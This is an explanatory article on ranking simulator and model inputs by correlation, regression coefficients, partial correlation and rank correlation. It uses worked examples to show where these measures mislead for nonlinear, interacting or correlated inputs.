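# Correlation, Rank and Partial Correlation as Measures of Variable Importance, and Where They Fail for Nonlinear Models

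## What it means to rank inputs by importance

An importance measure gives each input of a model a number, so that people can rank the inputs by their influence on the model's output. An engineer with a simulator of a nuclear waste site might use one to decide which rock property to measure more accurately. A bank with a trained credit model might use one to find out which of an applicant's details most affect the score. A common method that takes little computation is to rank the inputs by their correlation coefficients, which measure how closely each input moves with the output in a sample.

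A function f takes inputs X1 to Xd and returns an output, Y = f(X1, …, Xd). Depending on the field, people call the inputs features, covariates, predictor variables or factors. Because the inputs vary or are uncertain, each has a probability distribution, and so does Y. Helton and Davis (2001), in *Illustration of Sampling-Based Methods for Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analysis*, begin by asking how uncertain Y is, given the uncertainty in the inputs, and how important each input is to that uncertainty. Work on the second question is usually called sensitivity analysis.

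### Variance, correlation and R² in four runs

A toy simulator of a river computes the depth in decimetres as Y = 10 + 3X1 + X2, where X1 is rainfall and X2 is snowmelt. Each input is either low (−1) or high (+1), so there are four possible runs.

| Rainfall X1 | Snowmelt X2 | Depth Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | −1 | 6 |
| −1 | +1 | 8 |
| +1 | −1 | 12 |
| +1 | +1 | 14 |

Variance is the average squared difference between a variable and its mean. The four depths differ from their mean of 10 by −4, −2, 2 and 4, so the variance is (16 + 4 + 4 + 16)/4 = 10. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 3.16. The covariance of two variables is the average product of their differences from their means. The Pearson correlation divides the covariance by both standard deviations, which keeps the result between −1 and 1. Rainfall and depth have a covariance of 3 and a correlation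 of 3/(1 × 3.16), or 0.95. Snowmelt and depth have a covariance of 1 and a correlation of 0.32.

Linear regression finds the straight line that minimizes the sum of squared errors. With rainfall alone, the line is 10 + 3X1, which predicts a depth of 7 or 13 and is off by exactly 1 in every run. The errors have a variance of 1, compared with 10 for the depth itself, so the line accounts for 90% of the variance. This share is called R². With one input, R² is the square of the correlation, so it is 0.9 for rainfall (0.95² ≈ 0.9) and 0.1 for snowmelt. The two values add up to 1 because rainfall and snowmelt are unrelated across the four runs. As Helton and Davis note, when inputs are independent, their separate R² values sum to the R² of the regression on all of them.

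Rainfall wins, and nobody would dispute it. The trouble starts with less obliging functions, and before that with the question of what Y is.

### What the output can be

Y may be the output of a simulator, the prediction of a trained model, or an observed outcome, such as whether a patient recovered. For a simulator, f is a computer program that usually returns the same output for the same inputs, and the analyst chooses which input values to run. The analyst can also choose the inputs to a trained model, but its f was fitted to data in which some inputs usually vary together. For an observed outcome, f is unknown. Y is then the sum of f, the best possible prediction from the inputs, and noise, and the analyst has only the recorded cases.

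A ranking of inputs for one output may not hold for another output of the same simulator. In *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods*, Iooss and Lemaître (2014) use a model of a river beside a dyke, with two outputs: how far the water overtops the dyke, and what the dyke costs. They ran the model 100 times and computed squared standardized regression coefficients, which are squared slopes after scaling every variable to unit variance. The river's flow ranked first for both overflow and cost, at 0.28 and 0.25. Dyke height was a close second for overflow, at 0.26, but last for cost, at 0.00. The regression had an R² of 0.98 for overflow but only 0.70 for cost, which suggests that the zero may be unreliable.

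An input's importance to a model can differ from its importance to the real outcome. The difference is easy to see in a river simulator, where a quantity the programmers left out has no importance to the program even if it affects the river. It is easier to overlook in a trained model. For example, a linear model fitted to a curved relationship can miss an input that matters a great deal. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, separate an input's importance in the population from its importance in a fitted model and treat the difference as a form of error.

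Good models can also disagree about which inputs matter. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (2022) shows that when two inputs are identical, lasso regression puts all the importance on one copy, while ridge regression splits it equally. There is no way to tell from the data which is right. The same problem arises without exact copies. In *Nonparametric Feature Impact and Importance* (2020), four models of the same Boston housing data produced meaningfully different importances under a single attribution method, SHAP. Statisticians call the existence of many good models for one dataset the Rashomon effect, and *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) warns against treating any one of them as the truth about the data.

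### Importance to a model, to a task, and as a cause

The question "How important is age?" can mean several things. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, distinguish the importance of age in the process that generated the data, its importance in a particular fitted estimate, and its causal importance, which is how the outcome would have changed if a given person had been, say, five years younger.

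An input's importance to a model differs from its importance to the prediction task when inputs carry overlapping information. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (Bladen, Cutler and Wisler, 2025) describes an input that has a large regression coefficient and is strongly correlated with another useful input. Perturbing its values makes the model's predictions much worse, but removing it and refitting the model has little effect because the refitted model can use the correlated input instead. An auditor who wants to know what a deployed model responds to needs to measure the effect of perturbation, whereas a hospital deciding whether to keep paying for a blood test needs to know how well a model refitted without it would predict.

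Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, give an extreme example of how an input's importance to a model can differ from its importance to the task. In it, X2 is an exact copy of X1, and the model predicts their average. The model depends on both inputs. If X2 is held at 0, for instance, moving X1 from 0 to 2 moves the prediction from 0 to 1. But the task requires only one of them, since both carry the same information.

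An input's causal effect can differ from its predictive importance in both directions. An input can affect an outcome and still add nothing to a prediction. If X affects Y only through M, then X is a cause of Y, but as Raskutti and colleagues point out, anyone who already knows M learns nothing more about Y from X. An input can also help predict an outcome it doesn't affect. In an example from *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance*, earache and cancer are independent, so earache alone has zero importance as a predictor of cancer. But when gum-chewing is added to the model, earache acquires a non-zero score, because people chew gum for more than one reason and an earache explains some of the chewing that would otherwise suggest another reason.

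The importances of a model fitted to observational data also reflect the influence of unrecorded variables, so *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) advises care before interpreting them as causal effects. Importance measures can still help causal work by suggesting which inputs to investigate with an experiment.

### From reactor safety to random forests

Ranking simulator inputs by correlation owes much to nuclear risk studies. Helton and Davis (2002), in *Latin Hypercube Sampling and the Propagation of Uncertainty*, trace the sampling part of this history to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Reviewers praised the study for advancing risk assessment but criticised it for inadequately representing the uncertainty in its results. The commission then took an active interest in how uncertainty passes through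 complex models.

Computing time was the practical obstacle to ranking inputs. Iman, Conover and Campbell (1980), in *Risk Methodology for Geologic Disposal of Radioactive Waste*, describe programs with hundreds of inputs that could take several hours per run, so an analyst might have only 50 to 100 runs to work with. They recommended ranking inputs by partial rank correlation, which they credit to a 1976 report by McKay, Conover and Whiteman. In their own example, they ran a groundwater model of a hypothetical waste repository 200 times, with seven uncertain inputs, and fitted a regression to ranks rather than raw values. Two inputs stood out as influences on how much of an isotope escaped in a million years: how long the waste took to leach, and the isotope's distribution coefficient, which describes how strongly it clings to rock.

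With so few runs, the choice of input values mattered. Random sampling draws each value independently from its input's distribution, so it can leave whole stretches of an input's range empty by chance. Latin hypercube sampling prevents this. For N runs, it divides each input's range into N intervals of equal probability, draws one value from every interval, and matches the values of different inputs at random. The values of each input therefore span its full range even with few runs. McKay, Beckman and Conover introduced the method in 1979 in *A Comparison of Three Methods for Selecting Values of Input Variables* (reprinted 2000). They tested it on a program that simulates a pipe losing pressure after a rupture, using four inputs and 16 runs, and repeated the exercise 50 times. The estimated mean pressure varied about a quarter as much as under random sampling. They also proved that the method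 does at least as well as random sampling for such estimates when the output is monotonic in every input. Better sampling makes a coefficient more stable but does not change what it measures.

Large studies followed, including a reassessment of five nuclear power plants and the safety case for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, which Helton and Davis describe as the first operational facility in the United States for geologic disposal of radioactive waste. Sensitivity analysis also spread well beyond nuclear work. In *The Future of Sensitivity Analysis*, Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues list water quality, earth system modelling and epidemiology among the fields that use it.

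The coefficients of a linear regression summarise what each input does, but in a random forest, which averages many decision trees, or a neural network, an input's role is spread over the whole model and no single parameter represents it. For random forests, Leo Breiman proposed permutation importance, which measures how much the error rises after shuffling one input's values. An alternative, leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), refits the model without the input. Razavi and colleagues regard these machine-learning measures as a new generation of regression-based sensitivity analysis.

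Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tested how well tabular foundation models recover the true population importances of inputs. These networks take a table of labelled examples as context and predict new rows without further training. In simulations, they generally matched established methods such as boosted trees at recovering the importances, and often beat them.

### Definitions without a ground truth

"True" in that comparison means true under a stated definition. According to Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*, importance methods typically differ in how they define importance, and seldom in how they estimate an agreed definition, so "there is no ground truth for variable importance". Prediction methods can be ranked by their error on held-out data. *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) points out that this kind of test cannot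 determine which definition of importance is appropriate, because there are no known true attributions to score against.

An example from Yasenov and Adams-Cohen shows how far reasonable definitions can diverge. Let Z and W be independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, and let Y be their product plus noise. A third input, Q, is a stand-in for Z that has a correlation of 0.9 with it and no role of its own. With normally distributed inputs, their formulas give these values:

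| Definition of importance | Z | W | Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the best prediction need this input? | yes | yes | no |
| Fall in squared error from this input alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rise in squared error if only this input is missing | 0.19 | 1 | 0 |
| Average contribution over all orders of adding inputs (Shapley value) | 0.230 | 0.635 | 0.135 |

Z and W enter the formula for Y in exactly the same way, yet W scores five times as high as Z when the definition is the loss from leaving an input out, because Q can replace most of Z and nothing can replace W. By itself, each input looks worthless. (In a simulator without noise, dividing the two squared-error rows by the variance of Y gives what sensitivity analysts call the first-order index and the total index.)

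All of these rows are valid, but an analyst needs to know the purpose of the ranking to choose among them. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen match each row to a purpose. The value of an input alone suits a search for a cheap measurement that can stand in for a full set. The loss from leaving an input out suits a decision about whether to collect it in addition to the rest. The Shapley value suits dividing credit among several measurements that capture the same thing.

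### Where a correlation ranking can break

The inputs to the toy river were easy to rank because their effects were linear, no input changed the effect of another, and rainfall was independent of snowmelt. Other models can violate any of these conditions.

An input can have a strong effect but a correlation or linear coefficient near zero if the effect is curved or changes direction. Raskutti and colleagues give the standard example: if X is normally distributed around zero and Y = X², then X determines Y completely, but their correlation is zero. The dyke is a less artificial example. Its height had a coefficient of 0.00 for cost, but when Iooss and Lemaître moved one input at a time from several starting points, dyke height was among the four strongest influences on cost. A higher dyke costs less to maintain, but above 8 metres it costs more to build. With a flow of 1,300 cubic metres a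 second and the other inputs at central values, their formula gives a cost of about 0.68 million euros for a 7-metre dyke, 0.65 million for 8 metres and 0.69 million for 9, so a straight line fitted to these costs is nearly flat.

Inputs can interact, so that the effect of one depends on the value of another. If we change the toy simulator to Y = X1 × X2, the four runs return 1, −1, −1 and 1. Each input then has zero correlation with the output, although the two together determine it.

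Inputs can also be correlated with each other. In the earlier example, Y = 10 + 3X1 + X2, if rainfall and snowmelt are always high together or low together, only two of the four runs can occur, with depths of 6 and 14. Rainfall and snowmelt then each have a correlation of 1 with depth, and no calculation on those two runs can show that rainfall has three times the effect of snowmelt.

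## Pearson correlation, regression coefficients and partial correlation

Pearson correlation, the standardized regression coefficient and partial correlation all come from fitting straight lines to a sample of model runs. If the model is itself linear, the first two work perfectly, but partial correlation gives every input the same score. The reason also matters for nonlinear models.

### Pearson correlation as a one-input regression

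Suppose an analyst runs a simulator n times and records the input value xk and the output yk for each run k. Writing x̄ and ȳ for the sample means, the Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(xk − x̄)(yk − ȳ) / √[Σ(xk − x̄)² × Σ(yk − ȳ)²]

where each sum runs over all n runs. This is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, as in the toy river, because the factors of 1/n cancel. If the points lie exactly on a sloping line, r is 1 or −1.

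The squared correlation r² equals the R² of a regression on the input X alone. The least-squares line has slope b = Cov(X, Y)/Var(X), so its predictions have variance b²Var(X), which is Cov(X, Y)²/Var(X). Dividing by Var(Y) gives the share of the output's variance that the line accounts for, Cov(X, Y)²/[Var(X)Var(Y)], which is r². The correlation therefore has the sign of the slope, and its magnitude is the square root of the variance share. This can make a weak relationship look stronger than it is, since a correlation of 0.3 corresponds to only 9% of the variance.

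Chance also affects r. If an input is unrelated to the output, its correlation still varies around zero from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, or 0.1 with 100 runs. Helton and Davis therefore compute z = r√n and compare it with the standard normal distribution. A correlation of 0.2 in 100 runs gives z = 2 and a p-value just under 0.05, meaning that unrelated variables would produce a correlation at least that strong in about one sample in twenty. A simulator that always returns the same output for the same inputs has no random error of the kind that regression tests assume, so Helton and Davis treat p-values in such studies as guidance only.

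### Standardized regression coefficients

A correlation considers one input at a time. A multiple regression fits all of them together:

Ŷ = b0 + b1X1 + … + bdXd

Each slope bj is the change in the prediction when Xj rises by one unit and the other inputs stay where they are. The slopes are a poor basis for a ranking because they depend on units. Recording rainfall in metres instead of millimetres multiplies its slope by 1,000 and changes nothing about the river. The standardized regression coefficient (SRC) removes the units:

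SRCj = bj × sd(Xj)/sd(Y)

where sd is the standard deviation. An SRC of 0.5 means that the prediction rises by half a standard deviation of the output when the input rises by one standard deviation of its own.

When the inputs are independent, the SRC and the Pearson correlation are the same number. To see why, write the output as Y = b0 + b1X1 + … + bdXd + e, where e is whatever the linear terms leave over. It has variance σ² and no correlation with the inputs. The variances of independent terms add up, so

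Var(Y) = b1²Var(X1) + … + bd²Var(Xd) + σ²

Dividing both sides by Var(Y) turns each term bj²Var(Xj) into SRCj², so the squared SRCs sum to 1 − σ²/Var(Y), which is R². The covariance of Xj with Y is bjVar(Xj), because no other term in Y is correlated with Xj. Dividing that covariance by the standard deviations of Xj and Y gives their correlation, which equals SRCj, so the squared correlations also sum to R². If the model is exactly linear, σ² is zero and both sums equal 1.

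In a sample, these equalities hold only approximately, because inputs with independent distributions will still be slightly correlated by chance. In Iooss and Lemaître's river example, the squared SRCs for overflow sum to 0.84, although the regression has an R² of 0.98. The example uses a random sample of 100 runs, in which chance correlations of around 0.1 between pairs of inputs are normal and are enough to explain the gap.

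Squared SRCs are shares of variance only to the extent that the linear regression fits. Iooss and Lemaître recommend two checks. One is R², and the other is the predictivity coefficient Q², which uses a fresh set of runs that played no part in the fitting:

Q² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)²/Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here ŷ is the regression's prediction for a fresh run, and ȳ is the mean output of the fresh runs. Q² is the safer check when there are many inputs and few runs, because R² never falls when an input is added, even an irrelevant one. Fitting 22 irrelevant inputs to 100 runs of pure noise gives an R² of about 0.22 on average.

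### A three-input sum

Helton and Davis compared these coefficients, and several alternatives, on functions simple enough for a reader to work out the right answer independently. They took the functions from a book on sensitivity analysis and grouped them into linear, monotonic and non-monotonic problems. For each function, they generated ten Latin hypercube samples and ten random samples of 100 runs each to see how much the estimated output distribution varied between samples. They ranked the inputs using one Latin hypercube sample and, for some problems, the pooled 1,000 runs from all ten. They also controlled how the sampling program paired input values, which kept the correlations between inputs close to zero.

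The first linear problem is Y = X1 + X2 + X3. The inputs are uniformly distributed, X1 between 0.5 and 1.5, X2 between 1.5 and 4.5, and X3 between 4.5 and 13.5. All three slopes are 1, so the inputs differ in importance only because they differ in spread.

A uniform distribution of width w has variance w²/12. The widths here are 1, 3 and 9, so the variances are 1/12, 9/12 and 81/12. The output's variance is their sum, 91/12, so the inputs' shares are 1/91, 9/91 and 81/91. Each input's exact correlation with the output is the square root of its share. The last three columns of the table show Helton and Davis's results from 100 runs.

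| Input | Exact variance share | Exact correlation | Sample correlation | Sample SRC | Sample partial correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X1 | 0.011 | 0.105 | 0.066 | 0.105 | 1.000 |
| X2 | 0.099 | 0.314 | 0.318 | 0.316 | 1.000 |
| X3 | 0.890 | 0.943 | 0.944 | 0.946 | 1.000 |

Helton and Davis also ran a stepwise regression. This method adds inputs one at a time, starting with the one that accounts for the most variance, and stops when no remaining input makes a significant difference. X3 entered first, then X2, then X1. R² rose from 0.89 to 0.99 to 1.00, consistent with the exact values of 81/91, 90/91 and 1.

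These shares depend on the ranges the analyst chose as well as on the function. If a better measurement halved the width of X3's range, the three variances would be in the ratio 1 : 9 : 20.25. X3's share would fall from 89% to 67%, and X2's would rise from 10% to 30%, without any change to the simulator. An SRC ranks inputs by how much their assumed uncertainty affects the output, so carelessly chosen ranges make the ranking unreliable.

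The simple correlation does not detect the effect of X1 in 100 runs. Its value of 0.066 gives z = 0.66 and a p-value of 0.51. The exact correlation is 0.105, which is about as large as the scatter expected from 100 runs of an unrelated input. X1 and X3 also happened to be slightly correlated in the sample, at −0.04. Because X3 has such a large effect on the output, this is enough to lower X1's correlation with the output from 0.105 to about 0.07. A correlation of 0.105 reaches the 5% threshold at about 350 runs. With the pooled 1,000 runs, the p-value for X1 was 0.0007.

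Stepwise regression detected X1 with the original 100 runs (p < 0.0001). The regression already included X3 and X2 when X1 was tested, so the only variation left in the output was X1's own. In the simple test, X1's small contribution must be detected against the variation from X3, which has 81 times the variance.

### Twenty-two inputs

The other linear problem has 22 inputs, each uniform between 0 and 1. The output is the sum of the terms ci(Xi − ½), where ci = (i − 11)². The coefficient is 100 for X1, falls to 0 for X11, and rises again to 121 for X22. No input dominates. X22 accounts for the largest share of the variance, about 22%, which is 121² divided by the sum of the squared coefficients (14,641/65,307). X10 and X12 have coefficients of 1 and each account for about 0.0015%.

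With 100 runs, the correlation test found nine inputs significant at the 5% level. With 1,000 runs, it found 13 of the 21 that have any effect. Stepwise regression found all 21 from 100 runs, and X11, whose coefficient is zero, had no significant effect. With 100 runs, the correlation test also wrongly ranked X3, with a coefficient of 64, above X2, with a coefficient of 81, because X3 had a smaller p-value. The SRCs ranked them correctly, with 0.31 for X2 and 0.24 for X3.

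Helton and Davis found that Latin hypercube sampling gave more stable estimates of the output's distribution than random sampling for the three-input sum, but not for the 22-input function. They suggest that this function itself smooths out random error, because most of its inputs come in pairs with equal coefficients, so an unusually high draw of one can offset a low draw of the other.

Stepwise regression is unlikely to do this well on a real simulator, because both test functions here are exactly linear. Once the important inputs are in the regression, there is no leftover error to hide the weak ones, so even an input with a 0.0015% share stands out.

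### Partial correlation as two regressions

Partial correlation applies the same idea to one input at a time by first removing the linear effects of all the others. The toy river, Y = 10 + 3X1 + X2, is small enough to do by hand. For the partial correlation between snowmelt (X2) and depth (Y):

1. Regress depth on rainfall. The line is 10 + 3X1, and the residuals, which are the actual depths minus the predicted ones, are −1, 1, −1 and 1.
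2. Regress snowmelt on rainfall. The two are unrelated, so the line is flat at zero and the residuals are the snowmelt values themselves: −1, 1, −1 and 1.
3. Compute the Pearson correlation between the two sets of residuals. They are identical, so it is 1.

For rainfall, the depth residuals are −3, −3, 3 and 3 and the rainfall residuals are −1, −1, 1 and 1, so their correlation is also 1. Rainfall accounts for nine times as much of the variance in depth as snowmelt does, but both have the same partial correlation with depth.

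With more than two inputs, the procedure is the same except that both regressions use all the other inputs. *Uncertainty ranking*, from the documentation of the uncertainty-analysis library OpenTURNS, gives these three steps and advises ordering the inputs by the absolute value of the result, on the grounds that a higher value means a greater impact on the output.

That advice fails for the three-input sum because every partial correlation is 1.000. Helton and Davis write that for a linear model, partial correlations give no information on the importance of individual inputs, but their abstract lists partial correlation among the measures that perform well on the linear problems.

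### A measure of linearity

The tie has nothing to do with the small number of runs. If Y = b0 + b1X1 + … + bdXd + e, removing the linear effects of the other inputs from Y leaves bj times the residual of Xj, plus e. Let a be the variance of the first part. The squared partial correlation is then

PCCj² = a/(a + σ²)

When the inputs are independent, a is simply bj²Var(Xj), the amount of output variance that the input produces. In an exact linear model σ² is zero, so the ratio is a/a = 1 for every input with a slope other than zero, however small. (For an input with a slope of exactly zero, such as X11 in the 22-input problem, it is 0/0 and has no value.)

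Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss (2021), in *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*, use this to argue that partial correlation is "a measure of the linearity (and not the importance)" of the relation between an input and the output. The denominator a + σ² contains only the input's own contribution and the residual error. To give a share of the output's variance, it would also have to include the variance that the other inputs produce.

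An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. The inputs X1 and X2 are independent. X1 always accounts for 1% of the output's variance, the error accounts for the percentage in the left-hand column, and X2 accounts for the rest.

| Variance left unexplained | Correlation of X1 | Partial correlation of X1 | Correlation of X2 | Partial correlation of X2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
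| 30% | 0.10 | 0.180 | 0.831 | 0.835 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.302 | 0.943 | 0.948 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.707 | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.953 | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| 0% | 0.10 | 1 | 0.995 | 1 |

X1's partial correlation rises from 0.18 to 1 as the error shrinks, although X1 never becomes more important. Differences in an input's partial correlation between two outputs, or over simulated time, may therefore reflect how well the regression fits rather than the input's importance.

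The error need not be zero for the numbers to mislead. Qian and Mahdi (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences*, apply the coefficients to Y = X1² + X2X3 + X4, with all four inputs uniform between 0 and 1. This function is curved and has an interaction, though a linear regression still accounts for about 94% of its variance. They report these values:

| Input | Pearson correlation | Partial correlation |
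| --- | --- | --- |
| X1 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| X2 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| X3 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| X4 | 0.62 | 0.93 |

The squared correlations show that X1 alone accounts for about 37% of the variance and X2 alone for about 9%, a ratio of four to one. The partial correlations make X2 look nearly as important as X1.

In this example, partial correlations rank the inputs in the same order as SRCs. This holds for any independent inputs unless σ² is zero, because a/(a + σ²) rises with a. The values can still differ, since standardizing the toy river's variables leaves the SRCs at 0.95 and 0.32 and both partial correlations at 1. This contradicts a software wiki, Facilia's *Partial Correlation Coefficient*, which states that the two measures give identical results when inputs are uncorrelated, and Qian and Mahdi, who call them equivalent once every variable has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

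### Semi-partial correlation

A small change to the recipe gives a measure that does represent a share of variance. Semi-partial correlation removes the other inputs' linear effects from the input only, and then correlates the input's residuals with the original output. Its square is the gain in R² from adding that input to a regression that already contains all the others:

SPCCj² = R²(all inputs) − R²(all inputs except Xj)

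The squared partial correlation has the same gain in its numerator but divides it by the variance that was still unexplained before Xj went in:

PCCj² = SPCCj²/[1 − R²(all inputs except Xj)]

In Helton and Davis's three-input sum, the regression on X2 and X3 has an R² of 0.989, and adding X1 raises it to 1. The gain is 0.011, so the semi-partial correlation for X1 is √0.011, or about 0.105, the same as its SRC. X2 and X3 leave only 1.1% of the variance unexplained, and X1 explains all of it, so the squared partial correlation is 0.011/0.011 = 1.

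Both measures are easy to obtain. In the R package whose documentation is Pujol and Iooss, in *Partial Correlation Coefficients*, a single function computes partial correlations by default and semi-partial ones if the user changes one option. The example there uses the same three input ranges as Helton and Davis but squares the first input, so that Y = X1² + X2 + X3. Over the range from 0.5 to 1.5 a square is only slightly curved, and a linear regression leaves less than 0.1% of the output's variance unexplained. Integrating over the uniform distributions gives the exact values of both coefficients:

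| Input | Semi-partial correlation | Squared (gain in R²) | Partial correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X1 | 0.206 | 0.043 | 0.992 |
| X2 | 0.309 | 0.096 | 0.996 |
| X3 | 0.928 | 0.861 | 0.9996 |

X3 accounts for about 20 times as much variance as X1, but their partial correlations differ by less than 0.01. With an ordinary number of runs, a bar chart of the partial correlations would show three bars of nearly the same height.

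Within a single regression, semi-partial and partial correlation always rank the inputs in the same order if the fit is imperfect, whether or not the inputs are correlated. If g is an input's gain in R², its squared partial correlation is g/(1 − R² + g), which increases with g because R² is for the full regression and so is the same for every input. Choosing semi-partial over partial correlation therefore changes how far apart the inputs appear, but it changes the ranking only when the model is exactly linear, where it breaks the tie between inputs. Il Idrissi and colleagues point out, however, that two strongly correlated inputs can both have small semi-partial correlations even though each has real explanatory power. They suspect that this is why the measure never became popular in sensitivity analysis.

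### Where partial correlation is still useful

Partial correlation is a reliable guide to the sign of a linear effect. In the three-input sum, a random sample of 100 runs could easily have an accidental correlation of −0.12 between X1 and X3, which would make the simple correlation between X1 and the output slightly negative. An analyst relying on it would wrongly report that raising X1 lowers the output. The partial correlation of X1 in the same sample would still be 1, because the first two steps remove the effect of X3.

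Partial correlation is also good at detecting weak effects because, like stepwise regression, it removes the linear effects of the other inputs. An input with a 1% share of the variance has a simple correlation of 0.10, which with 100 runs is about one standard error from zero and easy to mistake for chance. If the regression leaves 10% of the variance unexplained, the input's partial correlation is about 0.30, or roughly three standard errors from zero, and few analysts would miss it. If the regression leaves 30% unexplained, the partial correlation falls to 0.18, a little under two standard errors, and the input might or might not be detected. The advantage over simple correlation thus depends on the other inputs having strong linear effects. Strong nonlinear effects stay in the residuals as noise.

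Detection also requires many more runs than inputs. With 100 runs and 99 other inputs, both regressions would normally fit perfectly and leave no residuals to correlate. *High-dimensional partial correlation coefficients* (Yang, Bai and Qin, 2025) surveys methods for data with so many control variables that conventional estimates fail. It finds that most existing methods mainly test whether the partial correlation is zero.

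## Rank correlation and partial rank correlation

A straight line poorly fits an output that rises slowly at first and then steeply. For curves that never change direction, Helton and Davis replace each value with its rank, which is its position in the sorted sample, and run the same calculations on the ranks. This often raises R² a great deal, but R² then describes the fit to the ranks rather than to the original values, and the inputs' order of importance sometimes changes.

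### The rank transform

The procedure has three steps:

1. Sort each variable separately. The smallest value gets rank 1, the next gets rank 2, and so on up to n, the number of runs. Equal values share the average of their positions, so two values tied for second and third place both get 2.5.
2. Replace the values of the output and of every input with these ranks.
3. Compute the coefficients of the previous section from the ranks.

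The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation computed on ranks. Replacing values with ranks also turns the standardized regression coefficient into the standardized rank regression coefficient (SRRC) and the partial correlation into the partial rank correlation coefficient (PRCC). Without ties, every variable has the ranks 1 to n and therefore the same standard deviation, so the slopes of a rank regression are already SRRCs.

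Here are five runs of a simulator that computes Y = X⁴:

| X | Y | Rank of X | Rank of Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 16 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 256 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 625 | 5 | 5 |

The Pearson correlation is 0.92 and the Spearman correlation is exactly 1. Any increasing function would give the same Spearman correlation, because the run with the k-th smallest input also has the k-th smallest output. A decreasing function reverses the order and gives −1.

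### Why several inputs spoil the straight line

With two or more inputs, the output's rank no longer depends on the rank of one input alone, and the relation between ranks is usually not linear. This is true even for a simple sum, Y = X1 + X2, where the inputs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A regression on the raw values has an R² of 1. In a large sample, each input's Spearman correlation with Y is 0.7, so the rank regression has an R² of 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98. This R² is below 1 because outputs are denser in the middle of their range than at the ends. The same small rise in X1 therefore changes the output's rank more near the middle than near the ends, and where the output lies depends partly on X2.

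Partial correlations depend heavily on how much variance the regression leaves unexplained, even when that is little. Helton and Davis report a PRCC of 1.000 for every input of their three-input sum, on the grounds that the model is exactly linear, but it isn't linear in ranks. The R² of any regression equals the sum, over inputs, of each standardized coefficient times that input's correlation with the output. Their SRRCs and Spearman correlations therefore give an R² of 0.993 for the rank regression. The weakest input, X1, adds about 0.0095 to that R², against 0.0067 left unexplained, so its PRCC should be about 0.77.

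### Helton and Davis's monotonic problems

Two of the functions that Helton and Davis tested are nonlinear but increase with every input. The first is Y = X1 + X2⁴, which they ran with both inputs uniform between 0 and 1 and again with both between 0 and 5. The second has six inputs between 0 and 1 and is, apart from a constant, the exponential of 1.5X1 + 0.9(X2 + … + X6).

| Function | Regression on | Runs | R², raw values | R², ranks |
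| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X1 + X2⁴ on [0, 5] | X2 only | 100 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| X1 + X2⁴ on [0, 1] | both inputs | 100 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| X1 + X2⁴ on [0, 1] | both inputs | 1,000 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Six-input exponential | all inputs | 100 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Six-input exponential | all inputs | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

Helton and Davis explain the lack of any gain on [0, 1] by saying that the function is less nonlinear over that range than its formula suggests, but this is only part of the explanation. A straight line accounts for exactly 75% of the variance of X2⁴ on any range that starts at zero, so the X2 term is just as curved on [0, 1] as on [0, 5]. The ranges differ more in how much X1 contributes to the variance. On [0, 5], X2⁴ goes up to 625 while X1 stops at 5, and X2 accounts for 99.99% of the variance. The function therefore depends almost entirely on X2, and ranking makes that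 relationship nearly linear. On [0, 1], X1 accounts for 54% of the variance and X2 for 46%. The straight line misses a quarter of X2's share, about 11 percentage points, and on balance ranking recovers none of it.

Even on [0, 5], ranking changes the apparent role of X1. X1 accounts for 0.0075% of the variance, but its squared Spearman correlation in a large sample is about 0.6%, some 80 times as much. In the 30% of runs where X2 is below 1.5, X2⁴ is at most about 5, so X1 strongly affects the order of those runs. The differences between their outputs are tiny next to an output of 600, but ranking gives them the same weight as larger differences.

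Among the regressions on all inputs, the exponential function gains the most from ranking, but the gain is easy to misread. When inputs are independent, the variance of the output can be split exactly into parts due to single inputs and a part due to interactions. For this function, single inputs account for 82% of the variance and interactions for the other 18%, so no sum of separate curves, one for each input, could explain more than 82%. The rank regression reaches 96% without interaction terms only because that figure is a share of the variance of the ranks, not of the output.

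The coefficients from 1,000 runs show the other effect of ranking on this function. Inputs X2 to X6 have identical roles, so X2 can represent all five.

| Input | Pearson | Spearman | Partial correlation | PRCC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X1 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| X2 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.88 |

X1 is 2.7 times as important as X2 by squared Spearman correlation. Their PRCCs are close together, at 0.95 and 0.88, because ranking has made the relation nearly linear.

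With 100 runs, X4 ranked second by Pearson correlation and fifth by Spearman correlation. Since X4 is no different from X2, X3, X5 or X6, this difference in rank is due to chance. Analysts should consider chance before interpreting a disagreement between raw and rank coefficients.

### A different model

Saltelli and Sobolʹ (1995), in *About the use of rank transformation in sensitivity analysis of model output*, found that ranking mainly increases the weight of single-input effects at the expense of interactions. An analysis of ranks may therefore overlook an input that acts mostly through interactions. This problem grows with the number of inputs and can make the analysis fail. Conclusions about ranks are also hard to translate to the original model.

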